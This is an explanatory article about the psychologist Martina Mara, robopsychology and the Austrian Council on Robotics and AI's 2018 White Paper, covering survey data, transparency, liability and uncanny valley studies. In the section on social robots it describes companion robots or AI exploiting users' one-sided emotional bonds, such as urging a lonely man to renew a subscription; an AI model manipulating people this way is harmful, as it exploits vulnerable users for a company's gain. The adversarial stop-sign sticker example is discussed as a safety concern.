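# Martina Mara and the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence

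## How the Council was set up in 2017 and why a psychologist sat on it

The Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence (ACRAI; in German, Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz) was a group of experts that advised Austria's technology ministry on robots and AI. The ministry, then the Federal Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology (BMVIT), presented the Council to the public in August 2017 and also called it the Roboter-Rat, or "robot council". In November 2018 the Council published a White Paper, *Die Zukunft Österreichs mit Robotik und Künstlicher Intelligenz positiv gestalten* (roughly, "shaping Austria's future positively with robotics and AI").

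Martina Mara, a psychologist in Linz who studies how people react to robots, was one of the Council's nine members. The members signed the White Paper jointly, so it is hard to tell what she contributed to it. Most of the evidence for what she brought to the Council comes from her career and from what she said in interviews and talks at the time.

### Mara and robopsychology

Mara worked in journalism and design before earning a doctorate in psychology. The European Forum Alpbach's conference profile, *Martina Mara*, lists media internships in 2003, print journalism in Vienna from 2004 to 2007, a master's degree in communication science from the University of Vienna in 2008, and then three years as a research associate in design. In 2010 she joined the Futurelab of Ars Electronica, a Linz institution that works between art, technology and society. She received her doctorate from the University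 of Koblenz-Landau in 2014. *Akzeptanz von Robotern* ("acceptance of robots"), an August 2017 fact sheet in which the technology ministry (BMVIT) introduced her, describes the subject of her doctorate as the psychological aspects of human-like robots. She was then 36, led the Futurelab's research on robopsychology, and wrote a technology column for a regional newspaper, the Oberösterreichische Nachrichten.

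Mara was a researcher at an art and technology laboratory when the ministry picked her for the Council. In April 2018, while serving on it, she became professor of robopsychology at Johannes Kepler University Linz, and the White Paper lists her under that title.

The word robopsychology comes from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which features a psychologist for robots. Mara told Fronius, an Austrian manufacturer that interviewed her, that her group in Linz had adopted the name but reversed its meaning, since she is concerned with the well-being of people and not the psyche of robots. In *We Need Human-centered Robotics*, an interview for the German research foundation VolkswagenStiftung, she was asked who her patients were and answered "Nobody", since robots have no consciousness. She uses the term for the study of how people perceive, react to and work with robots and AI systems. Other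 researchers still use it for the study of how robots themselves behave.

In the Fronius interview, Mara gave practical examples of her research questions, such as what a collaborative robot must communicate to its human partner and when, and how it should behave so that the person feels safe and not dominated. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an industrial robot that shares a workspace with people without a safety cage. She expected the answers to differ between people. Some would cope well with a robot that takes the initiative, others would prefer one that waits for commands, and novices would need different signals than people who know robotics. To study this, she planned to have test subjects work alongside real cobots in a simulated environment, and to combine questionnaires with camera and sensor data.

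### From a debate about jobs to a council

The ministry (BMVIT) had been exploring the subject for some time. In November 2016 it invited the public to an evening debate in Vienna, *Wenn Roboter unseren Job machen* ("when robots do our job") (BMVIT, 2016). In the invitation, it introduced Martin Ford's warning of a jobless future in *The Rise of the Robots* and acknowledged that experts still gave very contradictory answers. In May 2017 a Linz consultancy delivered *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a study by Scherk, Pöchhacker-Tröscher and Wagner (2017) that the ministry's innovation division had commissioned.

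Jörg Leichtfried, a Social Democrat, had been minister since 2016. Sabine Köszegi, the Council's chair, recalled its founding in *Zurück aus der Zukunft?* (2021), an episode of the Austrian parliament's discussion programme Politik am Ring. She said it became obvious under Leichtfried that Austria needed a strategy, and experts from several disciplines to help the government develop one. The ministry held hearings and then set up the Council. She remembered Austria as a forerunner in Europe at the time, and recalled a Swiss broadcaster calling to ask what a robot council was supposed to do. Mara had sounded less sure in 2017 that Austria was ahead. She said then that more and more countries were already developing strategies and that it was high time for Austria to think about its own.

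The presentation took place at the European Forum Alpbach, an annual conference in a Tyrolean mountain village. On 24 August 2017, the first day of the forum's technology symposium, Leichtfried, Köszegi and Mara sat on a panel with the sociologist Oliver Nachtwey. The programme entry, *The robots are coming. Be (not) afraid!*, treated as open questions who decides where robots will replace people and whether the Austrian economy would suffer if the country resisted. The minister shared the stage with a labour scientist and a psychologist but no engineer, which suggests how he wanted people to see the project.

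The Council was constituted on 24 October 2017. *Die Roboter kommen!*, in the regional business magazine Die Macher, reported that Mara's appointment was unpaid and ran for four years, and that the project had a budget of one million euros.

### What the Council was for

The members printed their mandate at the front of the White Paper. It begins with a general task, to identify and discuss the opportunities, risks and challenges of robots, autonomous systems and AI. From this the Council was to derive guiding principles, with opinions and recommendations on four matters:

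1. economic conditions that encourage innovation, exploit the potential of the technologies and keep Austrian industry competitive;
2. a legal framework that makes their use safe for people and society and complies with EU law;
3. measures to recognise possible dangers and disadvantages in time, and to cushion or prevent them;
4. public activities that inform people about robots and AI and respond responsibly to society's fears and worries.

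The mandate made the Council a consultative body of the ministry. The Council would regularly turn its principles into recommendations and proposals for the minister, but it had no power to approve a robot, block a subsidy or oblige anyone to reply. The strategic framework was meant for the ministry's own activities in the field. Other ministries handle questions about robots in nursing homes or AI in schools, and on those the Council could only publish its views. Its recommendations were open to everyone in politics, business, research and society, and it sought to work with related bodies such as the national bioethics commission and the council for autonomous driving.

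The fourth item is closest to Mara's field, and it is ambiguous. Officials can respond to fear by explaining the technology better, on the assumption that people are afraid because they know too little, or they can take the fear as evidence of a problem with the machine and ask for a different one. The mandate's phrase "public activities" suggests explanation more than redesign. Mara has argued for both. She told Fronius that the media often create false anxiety and that many people lack a basic understanding of the terms, but when she was appointed she spoke mostly about changing the machines.

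### The nine members

Two of the Council's members were engineers in the narrow sense. Andreas Kugi, of the Vienna University of Technology, works on automation and control, and held 93 patents as inventor or co-inventor when the ministry introduced him. Corinna Engelhardt-Nowitzki ran degree programmes in mechatronics and robotics at the University of Applied Sciences Technikum Wien. Matthias Scheutz, the deputy chair, is a cognitive and computer scientist at Tufts University in Massachusetts. Erich Schweighofer, a lawyer at the University of Vienna, specialises in information technology law, and Mark Coeckelbergh holds a chair in the philosophy of media and technology at the same university. Köszegi is professor of labour science and organisation at the Vienna University of Technology.

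Two other seats belonged to interest groups. Sylvia Kuba came from the Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents Austrian employees, where she led the work on digitalisation. The Federation of Austrian Industries (Industriellenvereinigung) was also to send an expert, but in August 2017 BMVIT could name only eight members and left that seat open. The November 2018 list includes a ninth member, Franz Höller, chief technology officer of the Linz company KEBA. He is not listed as the Federation's representative, but he is the only company executive on the list and very probably filled the empty seat.

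Mara was the Council's psychologist, but she was not the only member who worked on the human side of robotics. Scheutz directs a laboratory for human-robot interaction. Köszegi was about to spend a year as visiting professor in Aarhus on a research project about social robots, machines that communicate with people, often through a face or a voice. The White Paper's sentences about trust or human needs could therefore have come from either of them as well as from Mara.

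As an experimental psychologist, Mara could add ways to test how people respond to robots. When a robot arm hands parts to a worker, for example, an engineer can make sure it stops before it hits anyone, a lawyer can work out who pays if it doesn't, and a union will want to know how many workers will still be there in five years. A philosopher may ask whether anyone should have to work at a machine's pace. None of this settles whether the worker can tell where the arm will move next, or tenses up every time it moves. A psychologist can investigate this by varying the signal the arm gives, keeping everything else constant, and measuring what people do and feel.

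Mara made this case herself in 2017. She told Die Macher that the Council's mix of disciplines, with both industry and employees involved, was new and promising because the social and ethical perspective had too often received too little attention in the past. She wanted the Council to have international links and contribute at EU level. From her own research, she mainly wanted to bring in the idea that people's sense of safety matters alongside technical safety. In her view, machines should work flawlessly and also explain to people what they are doing and what they are about to do.

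She made a similar argument in a fireside talk with the AI researcher Sepp Hochreiter. The Upper Austrian think tank Academia Superior published an account of the talk, which introduces her as a member of the "newly founded" Council. She said that predictable behaviour is crucial if intelligent systems are to be adopted, that these systems must be able to give reasons for their decisions, and that people should recognise at once that a machine is a machine. Predictability and giving reasons are partly separate demands. A cobot can make its intention clear by lighting up the spot it will reach for next, without giving any reasons. When software sorts job applications, there is no movement to signal in advance, but applicants are owed a reason for the decision.

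The ministry did not explain why it had chosen each member, but its short biography of Mara suggests a reason in her case. According to the biography, she studies how to design robots so that people experience them as an enrichment and not as a threat. This work was clearly useful to a ministry that wanted to promote robotics and had promised to respond to public fears. It could also tempt the ministry to focus on how people felt about robots, even though a robot can feel like an enrichment to the people around it and still be bad for them.

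### The survey of August 2017

The same fact sheet included a public opinion survey by SORA, a Viennese institute for social research. SORA questioned a representative sample of 1,000 residents aged 16 and over, half by telephone and half online. For each question, the table gives one total for the two favourable answers and another for the two unfavourable ones. For the questions about feelings, the favourable answers were "enthusiastic" and "confident", and the unfavourable ones were "worried" and "angry".

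| Question | Favourable or agree | Unfavourable or disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings about robots in the household | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| Feelings about robots at work (547 employed people) | 36% | 54% | 9% |
| Would let a robot support them while walking | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| Would let a robot take their blood pressure | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| Would let a robot give them an injection | 22% | 77% | 2% |
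| Would let a robot operate on them | 22% | 74% | 4% |
| A robot could do large parts of my work (547 employed people) | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| The law should say in which jobs robots may replace people | 67% | 27% | 6% |
| Austria needs a comprehensive strategy for robots | 67% | 25% | 8% |

The gap between household and workplace is far too large to be due to chance. With simple random sampling, the margin of error would be about three percentage points for the full sample and about four for the employed. But part of the gap may arise because the two figures cover different groups. Pensioners, students and the unemployed answered the household question but not the one about work, and the chart has no separate household figure for employed people.

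Most employed people were worried or angry about robots at work, although only 27% thought a robot could do large parts of their own job. Fear of being replaced therefore does not fully explain their reaction. They may also worry about colleagues, surveillance, or having to work at a machine's pace, but the survey did not cover these possible reasons.

About two thirds of respondents would accept a robot's arm or let a robot take their blood pressure, but only about a fifth would accept an injection or an operation from one. Injections and operations scored the same even though operations are far riskier, which suggests that people were reacting more to the kind of contact than to a calculated danger. It is also unclear whether respondents pictured a robot steered by a surgeon, which was already in use, or a machine alone with a patient, so they may have been answering different questions.

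Mara told Fronius that hardly anyone has experience with physical robots beyond vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. So the survey answers record attitudes towards an idea, and they only loosely predict what someone will do when the robot is in the room. The chart also merges the half of the survey done by live interviewers with the half done by web form, which adds some noise because people tend to give interviewers more agreeable answers.

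An older European survey that Mara liked to cite shows how much the wording of a question matters. *Der Pflegeroboter* (Mara, 2018), written for a lecture on care robots, uses the European Commission's Eurobarometer 382, which asked 26,751 people in the EU where robots should be used as a priority. Space research came first with 52%, while private households got 13% and the care of children and the elderly 4%. The 13% need not contradict SORA's 61% for the household, because people can feel confident about a robot vacuum cleaner and still think that robots are needed more urgently in space.

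The 67% who wanted a national strategy was the most useful figure for the ministry, but it deserves the least weight. Respondents could agree or disagree with a single statement that included no cost or alternative, and few people will object to their country having a plan. Only 26% agreed strongly. These percentages measured social acceptance, the public's willingness to live and work with a technology. People can be willing to live with a harmful machine or refuse a useful one, so the Council could not use the percentages to decide which robots deserved acceptance.

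## What the 2018 White Paper recommended

The 56-page White Paper was the Council's first written opinion. The members addressed their advice to every ministry whose work robots and AI would affect. They fully adopted the three goals of an April 2018 European Commission communication: to strengthen industry and spread AI through the economy, to prepare for social and economic change, and to secure a suitable ethical and legal framework.

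The summary groups the advice under three cornerstones of a future Austrian strategy: smart governance (who takes part in the strategy and how it develops), smart innovation (research, investment and training) and smart regulation (law, standards and certification). A later chapter sets out five principles, and the longest chapter covers four fields of action: technology, research and the economy; work and qualifications; society and law; and public awareness. These divisions overlap a good deal. Retraining, for instance, falls under smart innovation in the summary but under work in the main text.

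The Council called its text provisional and advised against a single grand plan. It thought nobody could have complete information about such a fast-moving field, so the government should develop its strategy in small steps, monitor research continuously and build in regular feedback loops. The government was to pursue quick successes and urgent protective measures first, while starting slower reforms of schools and social security. This is sensible advice for an unpredictable technology, but feedback loops require something to measure, and the Council named no budget, deadlines or criteria for recognising failure. A government could therefore have claimed to follow the advice while doing very little.

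### What the Council expected of AI

The Council had looked at research on predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. According to its summary, the predictions did not converge, experts did no better than laypeople, and forecasters tended to place the arrival of AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing.

The claim about experts comes from an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced it to a misread spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala had compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 others, but the column they used recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a prediction, and some people, such as Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. They accepted the correction two and a half years before the White Paper came out. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by type of forecaster, 54% of those from researchers on general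 AI put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The correction did not change the finding that forecasters tend to expect AI within a generation, so the Council still had some grounds for distrusting forecasts.

The Council warned against rash predictions about AI because they could cause needless fear and unjustified scepticism about the technology. It did not warn against reassuring forecasts, which can be as rash as frightening ones if nobody can predict AI well.

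The Council acknowledged that programs had beaten the best human players at Jeopardy and Go, but judged that learning systems were still confined to very specific abilities. It held that the techniques known in 2018 could not yet achieve general intelligence, which it understood as the ability to grasp and solve new kinds of problems. As of late 2026, AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. These models are deep neural networks, a technique the White Paper describes, but they use far more computing power and newer training methods. The Council was right about the systems of its day but underestimated how capable this family of techniques would become.

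### Rights and transparency

The five principles are respect for ethical principles and EU values, the safety of the technology, human responsibility, attention to social and ecological consequences (including human needs), and broad participation by citizens. The first covers human rights (including privacy, dignity and autonomy), fairness, and the protection of vulnerable people.

The White Paper's most concrete demand is that AI systems be transparent and that the people affected be able to follow their decisions. The Council had in mind companies that were already using software to infer applicants' personalities from video interviews, lenders that were using predictions to decide on small loans, and US officials who were using them to estimate whether offenders would reoffend. The members feared that such systems would reproduce prejudices in their training data, and that nobody could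 trace how a system had weighted the factors. But they asked for transparency only as far as it was technically possible and helped to protect people. The first condition is a large exemption, since it requires the least transparency from the systems that are hardest to understand.

The White Paper mentioned two tools that experts were discussing. One was the "ethical black box", which it defined as a store of all information about a system's algorithms and its decision rules on ethical questions. The Council took the idea from UNI Global Union, an international federation of service-sector trade unions, whose ten principles the OECD summarised in *Ethical artificial intelligence* (2018). The unions wanted the box to hold operating data too.

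In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, the roboticists Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted a standard for something closer to an aircraft's flight recorder. The device logs a robot's sensor readings, movements and decisions, each with a date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot influence the robot, and when the memory is full the newest entries overwrite the oldest. The draft requires the name of a responsible person but makes the robot's decisions and the reasons for them optional, which is odd because the recorder is supposed to help explain those decisions.

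A record of a robot's decision rules shows how it should act, but not what happened in a particular incident. If a care robot runs into a patient's walking frame, the rules may show that it should have stopped half a metre from any obstacle, but only a log of events can show that its sensor reported a clear path at that moment. A neural network also has no list of decision rules to record. The Council itself distinguished neural networks, which acquire implicit knowledge through training, from systems that store explicit knowledge.

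The other tool was the counterfactual explanation, which tells people what would have to have been different for them to get another result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and explains that it would have agreed at £45,000. The general form of such an explanation is that a system gave score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have given score *p′* if those values had been different and everything else had stayed the same.

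Suppose the bank gives one point for every £1,000 of income and five points for every year in the current job, and lends to anyone with 50 points. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for one year gets 35 points. The bank can tell her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, or with four years in the job, without revealing the formula. Ideally the bank reports the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, but £15,000 and three years have no common unit, and Wachter and colleagues leave open how to compare them. They suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

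The method can also hide discrimination. Suppose the bank deducts 15 points from everyone in a certain district. An applicant there who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for four years again gets 35 points, and the bank can truthfully tell her that £45,000 would have been enough. She doesn't learn that she would have got the loan on her present income if she lived outside the district. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a better one next time. This explanation helps her get a better decision next time but hides her best ground for contesting the refusal.

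The Council noted that the right to an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not oblige anyone to disclose an algorithm, and it wanted better instruments at European level. The matter later went to court after a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the assessor had actually used their data. Handing over the algorithm alone would not be enough. The judges considered that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The ruling therefore supports counterfactual explanations, the second of the Council's two tools, for the people affected,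 while the other tool, a black box, is more useful to investigators and courts.

### Safety

Under its safety principle, the Council wanted robots and AI to meet general development standards, and it asked whether those standards needed changes or additions. It distinguished between machine safety, which prevents a robot from accidentally injuring someone, and IT security, which keeps attackers from manipulating the robot. It wanted developers to treat the two together and to consider how safe people feel.

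The White Paper contains an example of why safety and security belong together. A neural network trained to recognise traffic signs may fail to recognise a stop sign after someone puts a sticker on it. The car's brakes and camera still work, and the attacker has not touched its computer. An engineer who tests only for faulty parts will miss this problem, and so will a security specialist who looks only for intruders in the computer network.

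The Council did not decide how much proof of safe behaviour to require before a robot may be used. Developers can try to specify formally what a robot must and must not do, and then verify that its software complies. The members thought this needed more research and clearer law. Verification is difficult for a robot that learns, because new training can change the behaviour that developers verified.

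### Responsibility and built-in ethics

The Council held that machines neither can nor should take on moral responsibility, so people must keep it. It added that autonomous machines still need ethical controls, and recommended that developers build algorithms for ethical behaviour directly into a machine's architecture to reduce ethical violations.

The members gave little argument for the first demand, and even called the moral status of robots unclear. "Cannot" and "should not" also need separate reasons. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes a strong case for "cannot", arguing that an AI system that works by optimisation has no standing under norms, so it cannot bear any accountability, which falls entirely on designers, deployers and operators. The reason for "should not" is more practical. If a company could pass the blame to its robot, an injured person would be left with a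 culprit that has no money and cannot be punished.

The second demand closely resembles the published views of Matthias Scheutz, the Council's deputy chair. In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, he starts from the fact that designers cannot foresee every situation. A robot vacuum cleaner may start up with a cat on top of it, and a warehouse robot may stop for safety just as a worker runs past and collides with it. These robots have safety measures, but they fail in situations nobody planned for. Scheutz concludes that robots need to recognise moral conflicts and reason about them. *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents* (2017), published a year before the White Paper, made the same appeal for all cognitive systems that work among people.

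The two demands are logically compatible, because a machine can follow moral rules without being answerable for them. They seem to conflict because something that makes moral decisions seems open to blame. Scheutz uses the philosopher James Moor's types of machine agent to separate machines with built-in precautions from "explicit ethical agents", which process ethical information and decide what to do. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that Moor reserved a further type, the full ethical agent, for beings that can also justify their judgements, such as an average adult human. It also notes that many authors use "artificial moral agent" in a weaker sense that raises no question of responsibility. The Council seems to have meant something similar when it wrote of moral agents in a practical and not a philosophical sense.

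In practice they can conflict. Scheutz describes a care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the connection is down, so it has to break either its duty to consult or its duty to relieve pain. If it gives the medication and the patient reacts badly, the Council's principle requires that a person be responsible but does not settle which one. The supervisor did not know what was happening, the operator followed the manual, and the developers built the robot to weigh duties but did not make this particular decision.

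Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that goes back to Andreas Matthias in 2004. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), a gap is commonly acknowledged wherever people deny machines moral agency, as the Council did. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a dispute between fatalists, who think nobody can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* dismisses the gap as a mirage. That seems too quick, because showing that the robot bears no responsibility does not show that one of the people involved bears enough of it.

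Still, leaving ethics out of the design would not close the gap, which comes from letting machines act alone in situations nobody foresaw. The supervisor of a robot without moral reasoning can also be offline, and the robot will then either let the patient suffer or give the drug for a worse reason. The Council could have strengthened its position by saying that whoever decides to deploy such a machine is responsible for the range of decisions it may make, including ones nobody predicted.

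Building ethics into a robot also requires someone to choose which ethics. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out that there is no widely accepted ethical theory to build in. A developer who trains a system by rewarding good outcomes is already leaning towards judging actions by their consequences alone. The Council offered human rights, fairness and similar values as guidance, but these do not settle what the care robot should do when they conflict. Here, at least, the two demands support each other, because a person decides how the robot ranks its duties and can answer for that decision. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that a black box should also record the steps of a robot's ethical reasoning, so that investigators can find out why it made a wrong decision and who is accountable.

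### Liability, certification and legal personhood

The Council recommended keeping the basic principles of Austrian damages law and making the rules for robots more specific. A robot's error is not in itself unlawful conduct. Even when the robot acts autonomously, unlawful conduct must be traceable to its keeper, owner, user or manufacturer.

Liability that depends on fault can leave a victim without compensation. If a delivery robot swerves into a cyclist although the manufacturer built it properly and the owner serviced it on time, nobody has done anything unlawful, so the cyclist's claim would fail. The Council therefore suggested stricter maintenance duties and greater use of strict liability and product liability. Strict liability makes someone pay for the damage a dangerous thing causes, whether or not they were at fault, and product liability makes manufacturers pay for defects. These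 rules ensure that somebody pays, but they do not settle who is morally to blame, since a person can be liable without being at fault.

Because criminal law requires blame, the Council saw a risk that in some cases nobody could be punished. It expected duties of care to shift from users to manufacturers and keepers. It named *Verbandsverantwortlichkeit*, the Austrian term for the criminal liability of organisations, as a possible remedy, but translated the term as "shared responsibility", which is vaguer.

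The Council also recommended tools to certify and audit robots and AI, preferably at European level, to check whether autonomous decisions meet legal and ethical standards. It did not specify who should do the checking or how often. The frequency matters because a system can change after it is certified. The White Paper lists automatic improvement through learning as a feature of these systems.

The Council wanted to consider later whether robots should become legal persons, because rules for their use were more urgent. UNI Global Union had taken a firmer position in the principles that the OECD summarised, which said that machines should keep the legal status of tools. The Council could leave the question open without contradicting itself, because companies are legal persons too and the law can give a robot duties without treating it as a moral being. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*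 (2025) gives a reason why the question may return. When many autonomous agents are at work, responsibility may become too diffuse to be effective. Victims could sue a robot that was a legal person, but its status could also shield its owners unless the law required the robot to have money or insurance.

### Test environments for sensitive uses

The Council wanted trials to begin before all these rules were in place. It advised the government to identify applications that promised quick results, and to separate unproblematic ones from sensitive ones with high or unclear risks. Sensitive applications would go into "sandboxes" and "testbeds", where researchers, companies and politicians could learn from them together. The results would shape the rules for public subsidies. The Council also advised Austria, as a small country, to look for research niches and build on existing strengths rather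 than measure itself against China or the United States.

The White Paper's glossary defines a sandbox as an isolated area where nothing that happens affects the outside world. This isolation protects the public but limits what researchers can learn from a trial. In a mock-up apartment, they can test whether a care robot drops things. To find out whether a nursing home will cut its night staff once it has the robot, they have to study real homes, with residents who can refuse to take part. The Council did not explain how a trial would move from a sandbox to real homes.

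### Jobs, retraining and women in technical professions

The Council took a moderate view of the threat to jobs. It set aside the forecasts by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, in which automation threatens almost half of all jobs, because they do not distinguish between single tasks and whole occupations. A bookkeeper, for example, may lose routine entries to software but still handle conversations with clients. Instead the members cited the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna, which expected 9% of Austrian jobs to be automated, and the OECD, which considered about 14% of jobs at risk. A highlighted sentence in the White Paper presents these figures as a range from 9% to 14%, although the first is for Austria and the second is international. The OECD also expected major changes in a further 32% or so of jobs.

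These are also forecasts, and the Council had warned a few pages earlier that people are bad at predicting AI. It acknowledged that the effects on work were unclear. Following the economist David Autor, it thought that the total amount of work might not fall but that jobs might polarise, with growth in both highly skilled work and simple manual work. Software could also let less qualified people do harder jobs. For example, a taxi driver with satellite navigation no longer needs to know the city, which may save some people's jobs while making each driver easier to replace and cheaper to hire. The Council wanted measures against such precarious employment but did not propose any specific ones.

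The White Paper's most urgent recommendation on work was retraining. It reproduced a World Economic Forum survey in which employers expected that, between 2018 and 2022, 46% of their staff would need no retraining, 35% would need up to six months and 19% would need longer. Retraining the last group would be the most expensive, since few people can study for six months or more without an income, and the White Paper does not specify who would pay. The Council wanted companies and interest groups to share the task with schools and universities. It called for basic digital skills for everyone and specialist training in fields such as mechatronics and statistics. It also wanted employers to draw on workers' experience when they redesigned jobs.

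The Council wanted more women in technical professions, to relieve the shortage of skilled workers and to make the development of robots and AI more responsible. It did not explain the second reason, though a more varied team may notice sooner that a product works badly for some of its users. It called for programmes to interest girls in technical subjects and for the removal of open and hidden barriers in training and careers. Removing the barriers is harder, because programmes for girls do not help an engineer whose employer keeps passing her over for promotion.

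## Human needs and public acceptance in the White Paper, and Mara's part in it

The White Paper covers people's feelings about robots in its principles, its chapter on society and law, and its chapter on public information. A psychologist could have contributed more to these passages than to the rest. The Council wanted machines that suit people and also wanted people to accept machines, but it did not always distinguish between the two aims.

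### Machines that suit people

The Council wrote that robots and AI must follow human needs and allow for differences in people and in how they act, and that they must not force anyone to adapt to technology in an inhuman or degrading way. Researchers often call this approach human-centred AI.

The Council's principle depends mostly on the words "inhuman or degrading", because every tool requires some adaptation. Hardly anyone would object to a warehouse worker having to learn to read a robot's signal lights. If the robot sets a pace that leaves her no time to go to the toilet, she has a clear complaint under the principle. Many real cases lie in between. For example, a robot may take up so much space that she can no longer chat with the colleague next to her. The Council offered no test for deciding whether that is acceptable.

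The safety principle adds that people should feel very safe with robots and AI. Mara had said in 2017 that she wanted to bring this idea to the Council, so this is the closest match between her stated aims and the text, though it takes up only one sentence. The Council did not discuss what to do when this feeling doesn't match the actual risk. People may be uneasy beside a harmless robot arm that moves without warning, and a designer can help them by adding a signal. They may also feel safe beside a robot with a friendly face and a faulty sensor. That false sense of safety is part of the danger, and a good designer would want to reduce it.

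### Social robots and their psychological risks

The Council noted that manufacturers often give robots faces, eyes and arms so that people respond to them as they would to another person. It summarised research in which people credited robots with intentions, identified with them, felt sympathy and affection for them, trusted them and even lied for them. Some of these reactions occur with robot vacuum cleaners, which have no face. How strongly people react depends on the person and the situation.

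The Council also widened the term "social robot", which it thought could apply wherever people without special training have to deal with autonomous machines. That would include a delivery robot on the pavement or a cobot in a factory. On this view, a company that builds delivery robots has to think about psychology even if it doesn't intend them as companions.

The members saw the benefits mainly in robots that serve as tools. Exoskeletons (powered frames that a person wears) can make heavy work easier, self-driving cars can help disabled people live independently, and telepresence robots can connect isolated people with others. The risks they listed are mostly psychological:

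- People may feel less in control, and unsure how to deal with a machine that makes its own decisions.
- Highly automated workplaces may cause new kinds of mental strain.
- A person's self-esteem may suffer when a machine takes over something they were good at.
- People may form one-sided emotional bonds with machines, which could make them easier to manipulate and less interested in the effort that human relationships take.
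- People fear that algorithms will sort them into categories, and that the tracking of their data will make them transparent to others.

Several of these risks remain even when the machine works perfectly. If a translator loses her confidence because software now does her job faster, the certification that the Council recommended elsewhere would not help her, because the software is not defective. For the psychological risks, the Council mainly called for more research and a review of existing rules. It could have gone further and proposed a simple design rule, such as one that forbids machines from pretending to have feelings.

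Companies can exploit one-sided bonds between people and robots. A lonely man might, for example, grow fond of a companion robot that tells him it misses him. The robot feels nothing, but the company that runs it can have it ask him to renew his subscription. Companions that exist only as software have since made this risk much more pressing. Character.AI, which offers AI companions, has faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors.

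### The uncanny valley

The Council cited numerous findings that very human-like robots often provoke especially strong aversion. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed this idea, known as the uncanny valley hypothesis, in 1970.

Mori drew a curve with a robot's human likeness on the horizontal axis and people's liking for it on the vertical. An industrial arm is low on both. Liking rises as robots acquire a head, a torso and a face, drops sharply into the valley for robots that look almost human, and rises again for a copy that nobody can tell from a person. Mori thought movement would deepen the valley, so a moving android would seem eerier than the same one standing still. He based the curve on personal experience and conjecture, not measurements.

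One of the White Paper's references for the aversion is a 2015 article by Mara and the psychologist Markus Appel in the online magazine In-Mind. Its German title translates roughly as "Robots in the creepy valley: why human-like machines often seem eerie to us". Mara and Appel thus treated the effect as common but not universal. In her interview with VolkswagenStiftung, Mara said one explanation is a conflict of categories, in which people cannot decide whether to treat the figure as a human or a machine and so don't know what to expect from it. She added that researchers do not fully agree on the causes.

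Mara's later work makes the uncanny valley look less certain. In *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, Mara, Appel and Gnambs (2022) combined 49 studies in which 3,556 people had rated real robots, or photos and videos of them. They included only studies that used the same standard questionnaire, which measures human likeness and likeability, usually on scales from 1 to 5. People liked robots more as human likeness rose from low to medium, and the curve flattened at about three quarters of the scale, without the drop that the uncanny valley hypothesis predicts.

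The studies hardly included the robots for which Mori predicted a drop, so this does not refute him. The median score for human likeness was 2.61, and almost no averages were above 3.5. A third of the ratings were of one model, the small humanoid NAO. Mara and her co-authors concluded that they could neither confirm nor reject the uncanny valley. They rejected Mori's idea about movement because the curves for moving and static robots did not differ significantly, though only 19 of the 131 ratings concerned static robots. The typical sample had 21 people, and most samples consisted of students or university staff.

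The Council's sentence about aversion therefore summarised some studies fairly, but it sounded more certain than the evidence allowed. Designers can still have good reasons to make a robot look like a machine. People who recognise a machine at once are less likely to overestimate what it understands, whether or not a human face would have scared them.

### A robot on the lap

*Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, a 2013 paper by Mara, Appel and colleagues, describes an experiment that tested whether the way people first hear about a human-like robot affects their reaction to it. They recruited 75 visitors, aged 17 to 68, at the Ars Electronica Center, a museum in Linz. The robot was the Telenoid, a doll-sized android that transmits a distant operator's voice and copies the operator's facial movements in real time.

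The researchers divided the visitors at random into three groups. One group read a one-page science fiction story in which the Telenoid helps two people talk to each other. Another read a one-page leaflet with the same basic facts about the robot's looks, functions and purpose, and the third read nothing. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap and talked to it for five minutes. The museum employee who operated it asked everyone prepared questions and did not know who had read what. Afterwards the visitors filled in a questionnaire with scales from 1 to 7.

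| Introduction | Usefulness of the robot | Willingness to get and use one |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

The story group gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups on both measures. It scored 1.21 points higher than the leaflet group on willingness, about four fifths of a standard deviation, which is a large effect for one page of text. But its average of 3.95 is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the story made reluctant people undecided rather than eager. The leaflet did not raise willingness.

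*Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), in which Mara and Appel returned to the experiment, adds that the story group also found the robot less eerie. They had expected this because stories can give meaning to something unsettling. According to their analysis, the story worked by making the robot seem more human-like. This is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the uncanny valley, in which a more human-like robot should be eerier. The result can still fit Mori's curve if the Telenoid was already past the lowest point, but since the curve can explain either a rise or a fall in eeriness, the hypothesis needs a better measure of where a robot stands on it.

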